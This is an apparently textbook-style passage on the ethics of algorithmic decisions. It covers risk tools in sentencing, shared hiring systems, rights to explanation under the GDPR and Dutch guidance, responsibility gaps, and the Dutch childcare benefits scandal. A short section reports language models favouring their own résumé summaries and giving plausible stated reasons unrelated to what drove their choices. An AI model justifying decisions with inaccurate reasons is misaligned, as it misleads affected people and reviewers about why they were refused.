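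### Treatment as an individual

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes after a shooting from a stolen car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, lists previous arrests, age at first arrest, employment, stable housing and criminal associates among the tool's inputs. Loomis argued on appeal that a tool based on group data had denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016, partly because the score had not determined the sentence.

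The moral argument behind his appeal can be put like this:

1. A court owes each defendant treatment as an individual.
2. A risk tool judges a defendant by how other people with the same recorded traits have behaved.
3. So a court that decides by the tool fails to treat the defendant as an individual, even if the prediction is right.

One reply is that human judges generalise too. A judge who expects Ana to miss a third hearing because she missed two is relying on experience of other defendants. In a medical example from *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023), a woman in her early twenties goes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a nurse puts her low in the queue because the guidelines treat young women as low-risk for heart problems. She has a heart attack while waiting. The nurse judged her entirely by her age and sex, without using a computer.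 Taken literally, the objection's premises rule out nearly all prediction by people as well as machines.

The philosopher and lawyer Benjamin Eidelson offers a narrower account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her freedom to shape her own life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. It also requires not predicting her choices in a way that disparages her capacity to choose for herself. Generalising is then acceptable if it leaves room for what the person has done. The refusals of Ana and Beth both meet this standard, because they rest on hearings that Ana and Beth themselves missed.

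Suppose both women have since moved in with an aunt near the courthouse and held a job for three years. The judge takes this into account, but the program has no field for it, so Beth has a complaint that Ana does not. But Ana would have the same complaint about a judge who refused to listen, and the developers could add the field or use a language model that reads Beth's letter. A program with dozens of facts about Beth might even treat her more individually than a judge who effectively uses two, as most participants did in the bail experiment described earlier.

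Even the most accurate formula can wrong the person it assesses. If Beth's parents' convictions predicted missed hearings a little better than her three years of steady work, such a formula might rely on the convictions and nearly ignore the job. On Eidelson's account that would wrong Beth, and the court should stop using the convictions even if that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate. But it should also forbid judges to reason that way, because the objection limits which facts a court may use, whether a judge or a formula decides.

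### The same people shut out everywhere

So far, each objection has concerned a single decision. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that the serious problem appears only when many institutions decide in the same way:

1. An employer or lender that turns down a qualified person for an arbitrary reason does not, by that alone, wrong the person.
2. Shutting someone out of a large part of an important field, such as employment or credit, does need a justification.
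3. When many institutions use one system, or systems trained on the same data, their mistakes fall on the same people.
4. So the widespread use of such systems can wrong people, even if each system is fair by the usual measures.

Creel and Hellman defend the first premise, which sounds harsh, with the example of a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but it mainly harms the manager's own business, and they see no general duty to pursue one's own aims efficiently. A manager who rejects people for their race or breaks a promise about how the selection will work wrongs the applicants, but not because the decision is arbitrary. The premise fits private employers and lenders best, because courts and benefit offices have a duty to decide by criteria set in law.

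A simple calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, whether or not the employers' mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system, they all reject the same 100 people.

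A more accurate system can still be worse in this respect. If the shared system wrongly rejects only 5 per cent, the number of wrongful rejections halves to 500, but they all fall on the same 50 people, who are rejected everywhere they apply. The system may also reject equal shares of qualified men and women, or of each racial group, so a standard fairness test could miss the problem.

There is some evidence that shared mistakes in screening software could shut job applicants out of a whole industry. By 2021, more than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same screening product, HireVue. Different products can also share mistakes if developers train them on the same data. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, was for years the standard training data for image recognition. Different teams trained programs on it, and those programs came to rely on the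 same accidental cues, especially textured backgrounds. Such programs have, with high confidence, labelled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion and a dragonfly on a woven lawn chair as a manhole cover. In medicine, most of the patient data behind one generation of American diagnostic systems came from California, Massachusetts and New York. This is good evidence that shared data produce shared mistakes, but it does not show how many job applicants have been shut out of a whole industry.

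A defender of shared systems can answer that human mistakes were never independent either. When most employers held the same prejudice, they shut out the same people without any software. A shared system is also easier to repair, as the health-cost score was. Both points are fair, so a shared system may be better than what came before. They also give its owners a reason to look for the people it always rejects.

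Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up monopolies and adding some randomness to the decisions. In the example, each employer could interview a random 20 per cent of the people the system rejects. A wrongly rejected applicant would then have an 89 per cent chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.8^10), though employers would also spend time on unsuitable candidates.

Ana's and Beth's cases look identical here because the problem arises only across several decisions. It would occur if courts used the same program for bail, sentencing and parole, and the program repeated a mistake about Beth each time, whereas Ana would at least face different judges. A single judge who decided every case in the country would raise the same objection, but only software makes that practical.

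### A right to a human decision

If any of these objections succeeded in general, it would support a moral right to have a human decide. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020): accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to people outside the case. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

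Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judges on a different ground in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. Ana's judge could one day be judged too, which is not true of Beth's program. Unlike most of the differences considered so far, this one remains when the reasons and results are identical.

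Role reversal is of uncertain value, because a judge is very unlikely ever to need bail and the reversal is often only theoretical. Citizens could also provide some of it by writing rules that might one day apply to them. And if the right exists to protect Beth, she should be able to waive it. Offered a judge who needlessly jails 30 defendants in 100 or a program that needlessly jails 10, many defendants would choose the program. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the public also has an interest in who exercises the power to jail. This defence is more promising, but it supports human judges in criminal courts much better than it supports human doctors or loan officers.

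Alrawashdeh defends a more limited claim, that only moral agents should make "original" decisions, like those of a sport's governing body when it writes the rules. The reason given is that a victim must be able to tell someone "you have wronged me", and accusing a computer of this makes about as much sense as accusing a heart attack. Computers may make "derivative" decisions, like a referee's, if these trace back to a person who accepts responsibility. Beth can address her complaint to the officials who wrote the rule, so on this view she has no right to a human judge. The distinction is less helpful for a learned system, where the line between writing the rules and applying them is blurred.

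Pope Leo XIV takes a stricter view of some decisions. His 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It describes AI systems as lacking a moral conscience, since they neither judge good and evil nor bear responsibility for consequences, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. A passage quoted in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". In October 2026 the Pope told AI experts at the Vatican that decisions "affecting human life, freedom and the use of force" must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to Arab News' *Pope warns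 AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*.

Bail is a decision about freedom, so this applies directly to Beth. But requiring oversight is weaker than requiring a human decision, since a program could decide her case while an informed official watched and could step in. According to the same report, though, the Pope holds that some decisions must never be delegated.

The appeal to mercy adds to the earlier objections because a program can make only the exceptions that its design or training allows, while Ana's judge could have shown her mercy but didn't. But mercy that depends on the judge's mood is unfair to the next defendant, who may get less of it for no good reason. A court could keep the benefit of mercy by letting a person release defendants the program would jail, but not jail defendants it would release.

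### How people judge machine decisions

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) tested the comparison between Ana and Beth on 5,904 people in the United States. Participants read short stories about an action and judged it. They were randomly assigned to read that either a human or a machine had done it, and the story was otherwise the same. Each version of a story had 150 to 200 readers. If half of each group condemned an action, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points between groups of that size, so small differences in any one story mean little.

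Whether the participants favored humans or machines depended on the situation. They judged machines more harshly when someone was physically hurt, and were more willing to excuse a human driver than a self-driving car for a clear accident. In stories about biased hiring, admissions and promotion, they judged humans more harshly, but also gave them more credit for correcting a bias. They preferred human monitoring of school attendance and machine surveillance at an airport, and had no preference about cameras in a shopping mall. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute much of this to people judging humans largely by their intentions and machines by the harm that results.

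Some findings in this field have not been clearly replicated. In an earlier experiment, participants read about a runaway mine train that would kill four people unless someone diverted it towards one. They blamed a human repairman for diverting the train and a robot for failing to. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant effect in the same direction.

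Even a solid finding would not settle the moral question. Hidalgo and colleagues say explicitly that they describe how people judge machines, not how people should judge them. Their participants were reading stories and did not themselves lose a job or spend a night in custody. In the hiring scenarios, people were more forgiving of a biased machine than of a biased manager, presumably because the machine meant no harm, but the rejected applicant loses the same job either way. If these attitudes settled the moral question, an employer could make discrimination more acceptable by automating it.

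Attitudes do matter when they affect outcomes. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that people may reject a diagnostic tool that is more accurate than doctors because its failures anger them more than doctors' failures do, and that patients would die as a result. Distrust can also be a reason against using a machine. If defendants like Beth are less likely to return to court because a program decided their case, the court should count those missed hearings among the program's harms.

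## Explaining and contesting a decision

Someone who distrusts a decision will usually start by asking why it went against her. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, describes explaining as giving an audience the information it needs to reach a justified understanding, and that information varies with the audience's goals and abilities. A refused applicant needs different information depending on whether she wants to check for a mistake, do better next time, or argue that the rule is unfair.

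### Four answers to one question

Suppose the housing office scores applicants with a formula. An applicant gets one point for each month on the waiting list, 10 for each child, and 30 if her record lists her as homeless. She loses one point for every 50 pounds of rent arrears. The 100 applicants with the highest scores get flats, and this time the lowest successful score was 35.

Rosa has waited 20 months, has two children and owes 900 pounds. The family sleeps on her sister's kitchen floor, but the caseworker typed "staying with sister", so the software doesn't count them as homeless. Rosa gets 20 points for the wait, 20 for her children and none for homelessness, and loses 18 for the debt. Her total is 22, and the office refuses her.

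| Kind of explanation | What the office could tell Rosa |
|---|---|
| How the system works in general | The formula, and the fact that the top 100 scores get flats |
| Which factors moved her score | 20 points for waiting, 20 for her children, none for homelessness, minus 18 for arrears |
| What change would have altered the result | With arrears of 200 pounds she would have scored 36, and with a record of homelessness 52 |
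| Why the decision is justified | Why arrears should count against a family, and why a kitchen floor counts as housing |

Although the score is a simple sum, the list of factors doesn't show which one mattered most in Rosa's case, because that depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose the average applicant has waited 12 months, has one child and owes 200 pounds, and one applicant in ten has a record of homelessness. The average score is 12 + 10 + 3 − 4 = 21. Compared with that average, Rosa lost 14 points for her arrears and only 3 for having no record of homelessness.

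But suppose 90 of the 100 successful applicants had a record of homelessness, and on average they had waited 15 months, had one child and owed 200 pounds. Their average score was 15 + 10 + 27 − 4 = 48. Compared with that average, Rosa lost 27 points on homelessness and 14 on arrears. Both calculations are correct, but the first would lead her to a debt adviser and this one back to her caseworker.

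A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result, is more useful for planning, but it can mislead. If the lowest successful score rises to 45 next month, Rosa could clear her debt and still miss out. She might also conclude that she should move with her children from her sister's flat to somewhere worse.

Counterfactuals are good at exposing rules that nobody would defend in public. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a case in which an automated system rejected a loan application from a man in Finland. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

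Justifying the decision is a different matter. The office might say that tenants with arrears are more likely to lose their next home too, and Rosa might answer that she fell behind only because her hours were cut. They would then be arguing about housing policy, which no amount of detail about the software would settle.

### Why anyone might be owed reasons

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used it in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain it. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

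In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses this case to argue that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. A teacher who doesn't know what raises her score can't work towards a better one, and she can't find an error in it without knowing how the city calculated it. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is strong enough to support a right to explanation when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it, as with courts, welfare offices and much of the credit market.

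Vredenburgh argues that people need the reasons for a decision as well as evidence of unfairness, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and unless the employer says what the test is supposed to show, they have little chance of seeing that they have grounds for complaint.

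A detailed explanation may be accurate but unreadable, a simple one may be too vague to use, and writing a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people the main rules and the reasons for them, plus free help from someone who understands the system. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, a state senator complained that people got "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. A caseworker could have identified the missing item without knowing anything about the code.

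Lazar thinks decision-makers owe an explanation mainly to the political community, not to the person refused. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. Residents can't tell who was appointed, so even a real constable's order to pick up litter gives them no reason to obey. On this view, power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether the people using it have the authority and are following the rules. Vredenburgh's argument gives Rosa a claim to know how the points work, while Lazar's gives that claim to every resident of the borough, including people who will never need a council flat. An auditor or an elected committee could do the checking for them.

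Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more pessimistic about whether citizens could check at all. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates the worry about opacity from the more familiar one about secrecy, because a government could publish everything and people might still be unable to follow it. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. Danaher fears that citizens will end up in the same position with, say, a tax authority's software. He thinks they should be able to examine and criticise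 the factors it uses to identify likely tax evaders, not just know that this is its purpose.

The second premise is true of some systems and false of others. Rosa can follow the points formula far more easily than an officer's private judgement, so in her case automation helps. The first premise is also demanding, since few people understand the tax code and most rely on accountants or on their representatives to object to it. Danaher judges legitimacy by results as well as procedure. He accepts that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom overstretched staff would miss, and might reduce the effect of officials' unconscious biases, so he doubts that governments should simply refuse to use them.

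### Opaque people and tested machines

A common reply is that we don't really know why people decide as they do either, as the bail experiment with the two-factor rule suggests. An officer who had refused Rosa would probably have given her a fluent account put together afterwards.

Lazar answers that an institution can explain its decisions without anyone knowing what the officer was thinking. It can show what procedure the officer followed, what evidence was on file, what rationale the officer gave, whether similar applicants got similar treatment, and who authorised the decision. I think this is right, but it is not a reason to prefer human decision-makers to machines.

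 A well-documented machine can meet the same standard, and Rosa's formula meets most of it already.

A harder reply to answer is that a good record matters more than an explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts the example but thinks it depends on three features of medicine: researchers can test the treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A housing office can't run a similar test on the families it refuses.

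Even an excellent record doesn't show whether the system decided Rosa's case correctly. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time still gets 10 of the 1,000 applicants wrong, and she needs some way to show that she is one of the 10. The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* concludes that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. The medical example supports only a narrower conclusion, that a tested record can stand in for an explanation where people can measure the results and the decision-maker wants what the patient wants.

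### The Dun and Bradstreet ruling

European law has moved towards giving people reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers long disagreed about how much this required, and as late as 2022 Lazar called the right to an explanation "possibly spurious".

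The case that clarified it began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the assessment, and another court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

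The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

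A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

Under the ruling, Rosa would learn which facts counted and perhaps what would have changed the outcome. The ruling helps her much less in judging whether the decision was justified, since a company can accurately describe how it applied a bad rule. The words "actually applied" also create a problem for complicated systems, because their owners may not know what procedure was applied to a particular person.

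### When the explanation doesn't match the system

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed this problem in draft guidance published for consultation in April 2026. PPC Land reports that the authority places models on a scale from "insightful" to opaque. Rosa's formula is at the insightful end because it has few factors, each always pushes the score in the same direction, and doubling the arrears doubles the penalty. In an opaque model, owing 300 pounds less might help her, but owing 600 pounds less might hurt her.

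For models in between, developers use methods that estimate an explanation from outside the model. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each factor contributed to a particular result. Developers can also build a simple model that imitates the complicated one and explain the simple model instead. Vredenburgh is fairly hopeful about such methods but concedes that a simplified account can give people a false sense of understanding.

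A high rate of agreement between an imitation and the real model can be misleading. The housing office refuses 900 of 1,000 applicants, so an imitation that refuses everybody agrees with the real model 90 per cent of the time and explains nothing. Even if an imitation agrees 97 per cent of the time, its 30 mismatches could all involve applicants near the cutoff, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

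According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority cites a study that found no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The authority considers no technique good enough for opaque models. It wants organisations to find out, before they start using a system, whether they can explain its decisions.

The authority also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model to explain its own answer. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This shows that the answer is correct, but not how the model arrived at it. Anyone can check the answer in arithmetic, so the distinction matters more in a housing decision, where a plausible reason may have had nothing to do with the result.

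The 2025 hiring experiments, in which models favoured their own résumé summaries, show how this could happen. A model that had to justify such a choice could easily cite the chosen candidate's clear writing or relevant experience, and the rejected candidate would then try to fix the wrong thing.

Staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a language model ranks Rosa 300th and gives her arrears as the reason. The office removes the arrears from her file and runs it several times, because the order may vary between runs. She stays near 300th. The office then deletes the word "resistant" from a caseworker's note, and she moves up to 80th. Her low rank therefore depended on the word in the note, although the arrears were a possible reason for refusing her.

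Lawyers disagree about how much room the draft leaves for language models. A commentary on Mondaq calls it one of the strictest positions so far and reads it as suggesting that it may be practically impossible to use an opaque language model for automated decisions lawfully. The commentary adds that the relevant laws generally don't demand perfect explanations, and that a business can still describe its data, its policies, how it tested the model and what human review it offers. That description would give Rosa a decent general explanation, but wouldn't tell her which facts about her mattered. The guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed in May, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens promised a final version later in 2026 in a workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

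A housing office could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to read the notes and fill in the fields, and a published formula to calculate the score. The model might still misread a note, but Rosa could see the entry "not homeless" and compare it with what she had told her caseworker.

### What a challenge needs besides an explanation

An Uber driver with two years' experience and high ratings lost his job after the company's software flagged his account. According to Mostowy (2022), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Uber told him only that he was accused of "fraudulent activities". He asked for details and a meeting but got neither. A fuller explanation would have helped him, but he also needed someone at Uber who would listen and could restore his account. Vredenburgh likewise argues that knowing why the welfare office stopped a benefit is little use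 to people who can't appeal, and that they need the explanation to tell whether they should.

To contest a decision, people must first know that a machine was involved and that they can object. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). Missed deadlines and unsuccessful appeals further reduce the number of errors corrected. If an office wrongly refuses 100 people, 60 know they can appeal, half of those appeal in time, and reviewers correct half of the appealed decisions, only 15 of the 100 get the decision they should have had.

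They also need to see their data, including what the system inferred about them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that employers who use assessment software may see results that the candidate doesn't, which makes it difficult or even impossible for the candidate to defend herself. Correcting the data can mean adding missing facts as well as fixing typing errors. The entry "Staying with sister" is true, but Rosa has to be able to add that she sleeps on the kitchen floor and dispute the conclusion that she is housed.

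Under the GDPR an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for an explanation, and up to two more if the case is complex. By then the office will have let all 100 flats. It could keep a few back for people whose appeals succeed, or put those people at the top of the next list. Rosa also needs enough time to appeal, and shouldn't have to produce old documents that the office could get more easily, as people had to under Robodebt.

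Finally, the reviewer must be able to change the result. According to the Mondaq commentary, California's rules on automated decisions count human involvement only if the person reviews the output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision. Running the formula again on Rosa's unchanged record will give 22 again, but a reviewer who can read the caseworker's note, ring the sister and change the field will get 52, and Rosa will get a flat.

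If the reviewer changes only Rosa's record, the next family sleeping on a kitchen floor will have the same problem. Vredenburgh's free advisers could help, because an adviser who sees thirty such families will notice a pattern that no single family could. The adviser can then raise the definition of "homeless" with the councillors who can rewrite it.

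## Who is responsible when a machine decides wrongly

Suppose Rosa wins her appeal, but only after her children have spent another winter sleeping on her sister's kitchen floor. If she asks who was responsible for that, she could mean at least five things.

She could be asking what caused it. The caseworker's entry, the points formula and the shortage of flats all contributed. She could be asking who is to blame, which is harder to answer, because people deserve blame only if they did wrong without a good excuse, and the caseworker who typed "staying with sister" wrote something true. She could want an account of what happened, or repair, such as a flat or money. The office may owe her both even if nobody deserves blame. Or she could be asking who is legally liable, meaning who a court would order to pay. The law sometimes imposes liability without fault, for instance when a product injures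 someone even though its manufacturer took every reasonable precaution.

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. Philosophers who worry about such gaps are usually concerned with blame. Even if no one can fairly be blamed, the council can still owe Rosa an explanation and a flat.

### Why learning machines might leave nobody to blame

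Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, we hold the user responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Users know what a candle normally does, so they have control over it. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

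1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee how it would behave.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully control or foresee its behaviour.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there are cases in which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to passengers' movements and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Such a system also has to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either do without these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

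The second premise covers fewer systems than it may seem to. A bank can train a credit model, test it and leave it unchanged until the next version, so it has a chance to learn how the model behaves before the model refuses anyone. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible for a false alarm. But the developers had control over that balance, so if they deserve no blame, it is because they chose well.

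The first premise is true only if "foresee" has a fairly weak meaning. If tests show that a system wrongly stops 1 per cent of benefit payments, an office that runs it on 50,000 payments can expect about 500 wrongful stops, though it can't say whose. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. Yet we blame a haulage firm that skips its brake checks, even though it doesn't know which lorry will crash. Responsibility depends on whether the people in charge knew, or should have found out, how often the system goes wrong, and whether they took reasonable care. If they did take care, the remaining errors may be nobody's fault.

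Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. On their view, a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

War makes the gap harder to accept, because some killings seem to demand a culprit. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. The argument runs roughly as follows:

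1. It is permissible to fight with a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, because they built the weapon to make its own choices. The commanding officer can't, because she doesn't control those choices. The weapon can't, because nobody can punish it.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The second premise does not always hold for the officer. If she sends the weapon into a village knowing that it often mistakes farmers for soldiers, she is reckless, and it would be fair to try her. The premise is more convincing when the weapon has passed every test and then does something nobody had reason to expect. The first premise is also harder to apply to loans or housing, where few people think that someone must be to blame for every wrong refusal.

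### People and organisations that could answer

Even blameless users can be made to pay for a risk they knowingly took. Veluwenkamp (2022) cites Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's proposal to hold drivers of self-driving cars collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. If a million drivers had 50 serious crashes a year, each costing 400,000 euros, an annual premium of 20 euros per driver would cover the losses without finding anyone at fault.

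Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Such a person could explain the failure, apologise and resign. But it would be unjust to jail her for a killing she could not have foreseen, and her earlier consent doesn't make her guilty of it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead locates responsibility in the military chain of command. This is a more promising account of blame because it directs attention to what each officer decided.

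Outside the army, the obvious candidate for responsibility is the organisation. A council can owe Rosa an explanation and a flat whether or not any employee did wrong, and it has more money than the caseworker. Blame is harder to assign. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in blame long before machine learning. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a harm, each may have a decent excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

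If gaps in responsibility existed long before machines, machines may add nothing new to worry about. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would treat machines the same way, provided that the makers keep the failure rate as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that this argument comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while lawyers are still arguing about what reasonable care would be for AI.

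Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a proper target for blame, then nobody ought to be blamed and nothing is missing. The second claim is right but incomplete. A victim's anger doesn't make anyone blameworthy. But when a machine replaces an official who would have been at fault for the same decision, the victim loses someone she could have confronted, and the office loses an employee with a reason to be careful. Both losses matter, whether or not we call them a gap.

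Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots produce responsibility gaps but thinks these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about words, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a better reason for concern: the more often people can legitimately escape blame, the less incentive they have to prevent harm.

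### When a gap might be welcome

A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong someone, in a sense, whatever she does. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can be good to have nobody responsible for such choices:

1. Some moral choices are tragic, because the obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet.
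2. People cope by pretending that there was no conflict, by taking responsibility themselves, or by handing the choice to someone else, and each of these has costs.
3. A machine can take over the choice without suffering from it, as a person would.
4. So it is sometimes better to delegate a tragic choice to a machine and accept that no one is responsible for the result.

People who take responsibility can suffer unfair blame and lasting guilt. Passing the choice to other people may only move the distress to them, as happened when Facebook hired moderators to look at traumatic material all day. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account.

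Drawing lots would also spare the doctor. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often suitable, but thinks some choices, such as dividing a budget among hospitals, must be made by reasoning about many factors. Ezio Di Nucci makes a more serious objection. Managers who hand the budget to a machine would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, and he questions why delegating should change that. Danaher replies that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic outcome, and that people can be blameless for delegating a choice they could not have made blamelessly themselves.

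This reply only partly fits the housing office. With 100 flats and 1,000 applicants, somebody in need will go without, and it would be cruel to blame the officer for that. But Rosa was refused because of a misleading record, which is a mistake rather than a tragic choice. The shortage may also result from decisions about how many flats to build. An official who calls every refusal tragic can hide both the mistakes and those decisions. Danaher recognises the danger that people will use machines to obscure their own part in a harm, and wants open discussion of whether a choice is tragic before anyone delegates it. He suggests public insurance funds for serious unexpected harm.

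### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which they think the debate has wrongly treated as one problem. They stress that systems that don't learn can also produce these gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that was avoidable, but that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
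| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain themselves to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | A manager who looks only at a system's technical benefits |

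The first three gaps concern what happens after a harm, while the fourth concerns preventing it. A remedy for one may leave the others open. Insurance would compensate a crash victim without explaining the crash, and an explanation of a diagnosis would not make a manager care about the next patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, which includes being able to trace outcomes to someone who understands the system.

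### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the amount later. From 2013 its benefits office used a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications, to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model scored each application, and the office sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

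The officials checking an application could see that it had scored high, but not why. Amnesty International, which examined the model in 2021, criticised this in particular. An official who doesn't know what raised the suspicion can't judge whether it was reasonable, and may keep looking until something turns up.

The office, not the model, set the consequences when officials found a problem. For years it read the law as all or nothing, so a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost 16,500 euros, the benefit covered 15,000, and the parents paid only 1,000 of the remaining 1,500. They had paid for about 97 per cent of the care, so a proportionate correction would have been about 455 euros, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the full 15,000. The office also classed many parents as deliberate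 or grossly negligent, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

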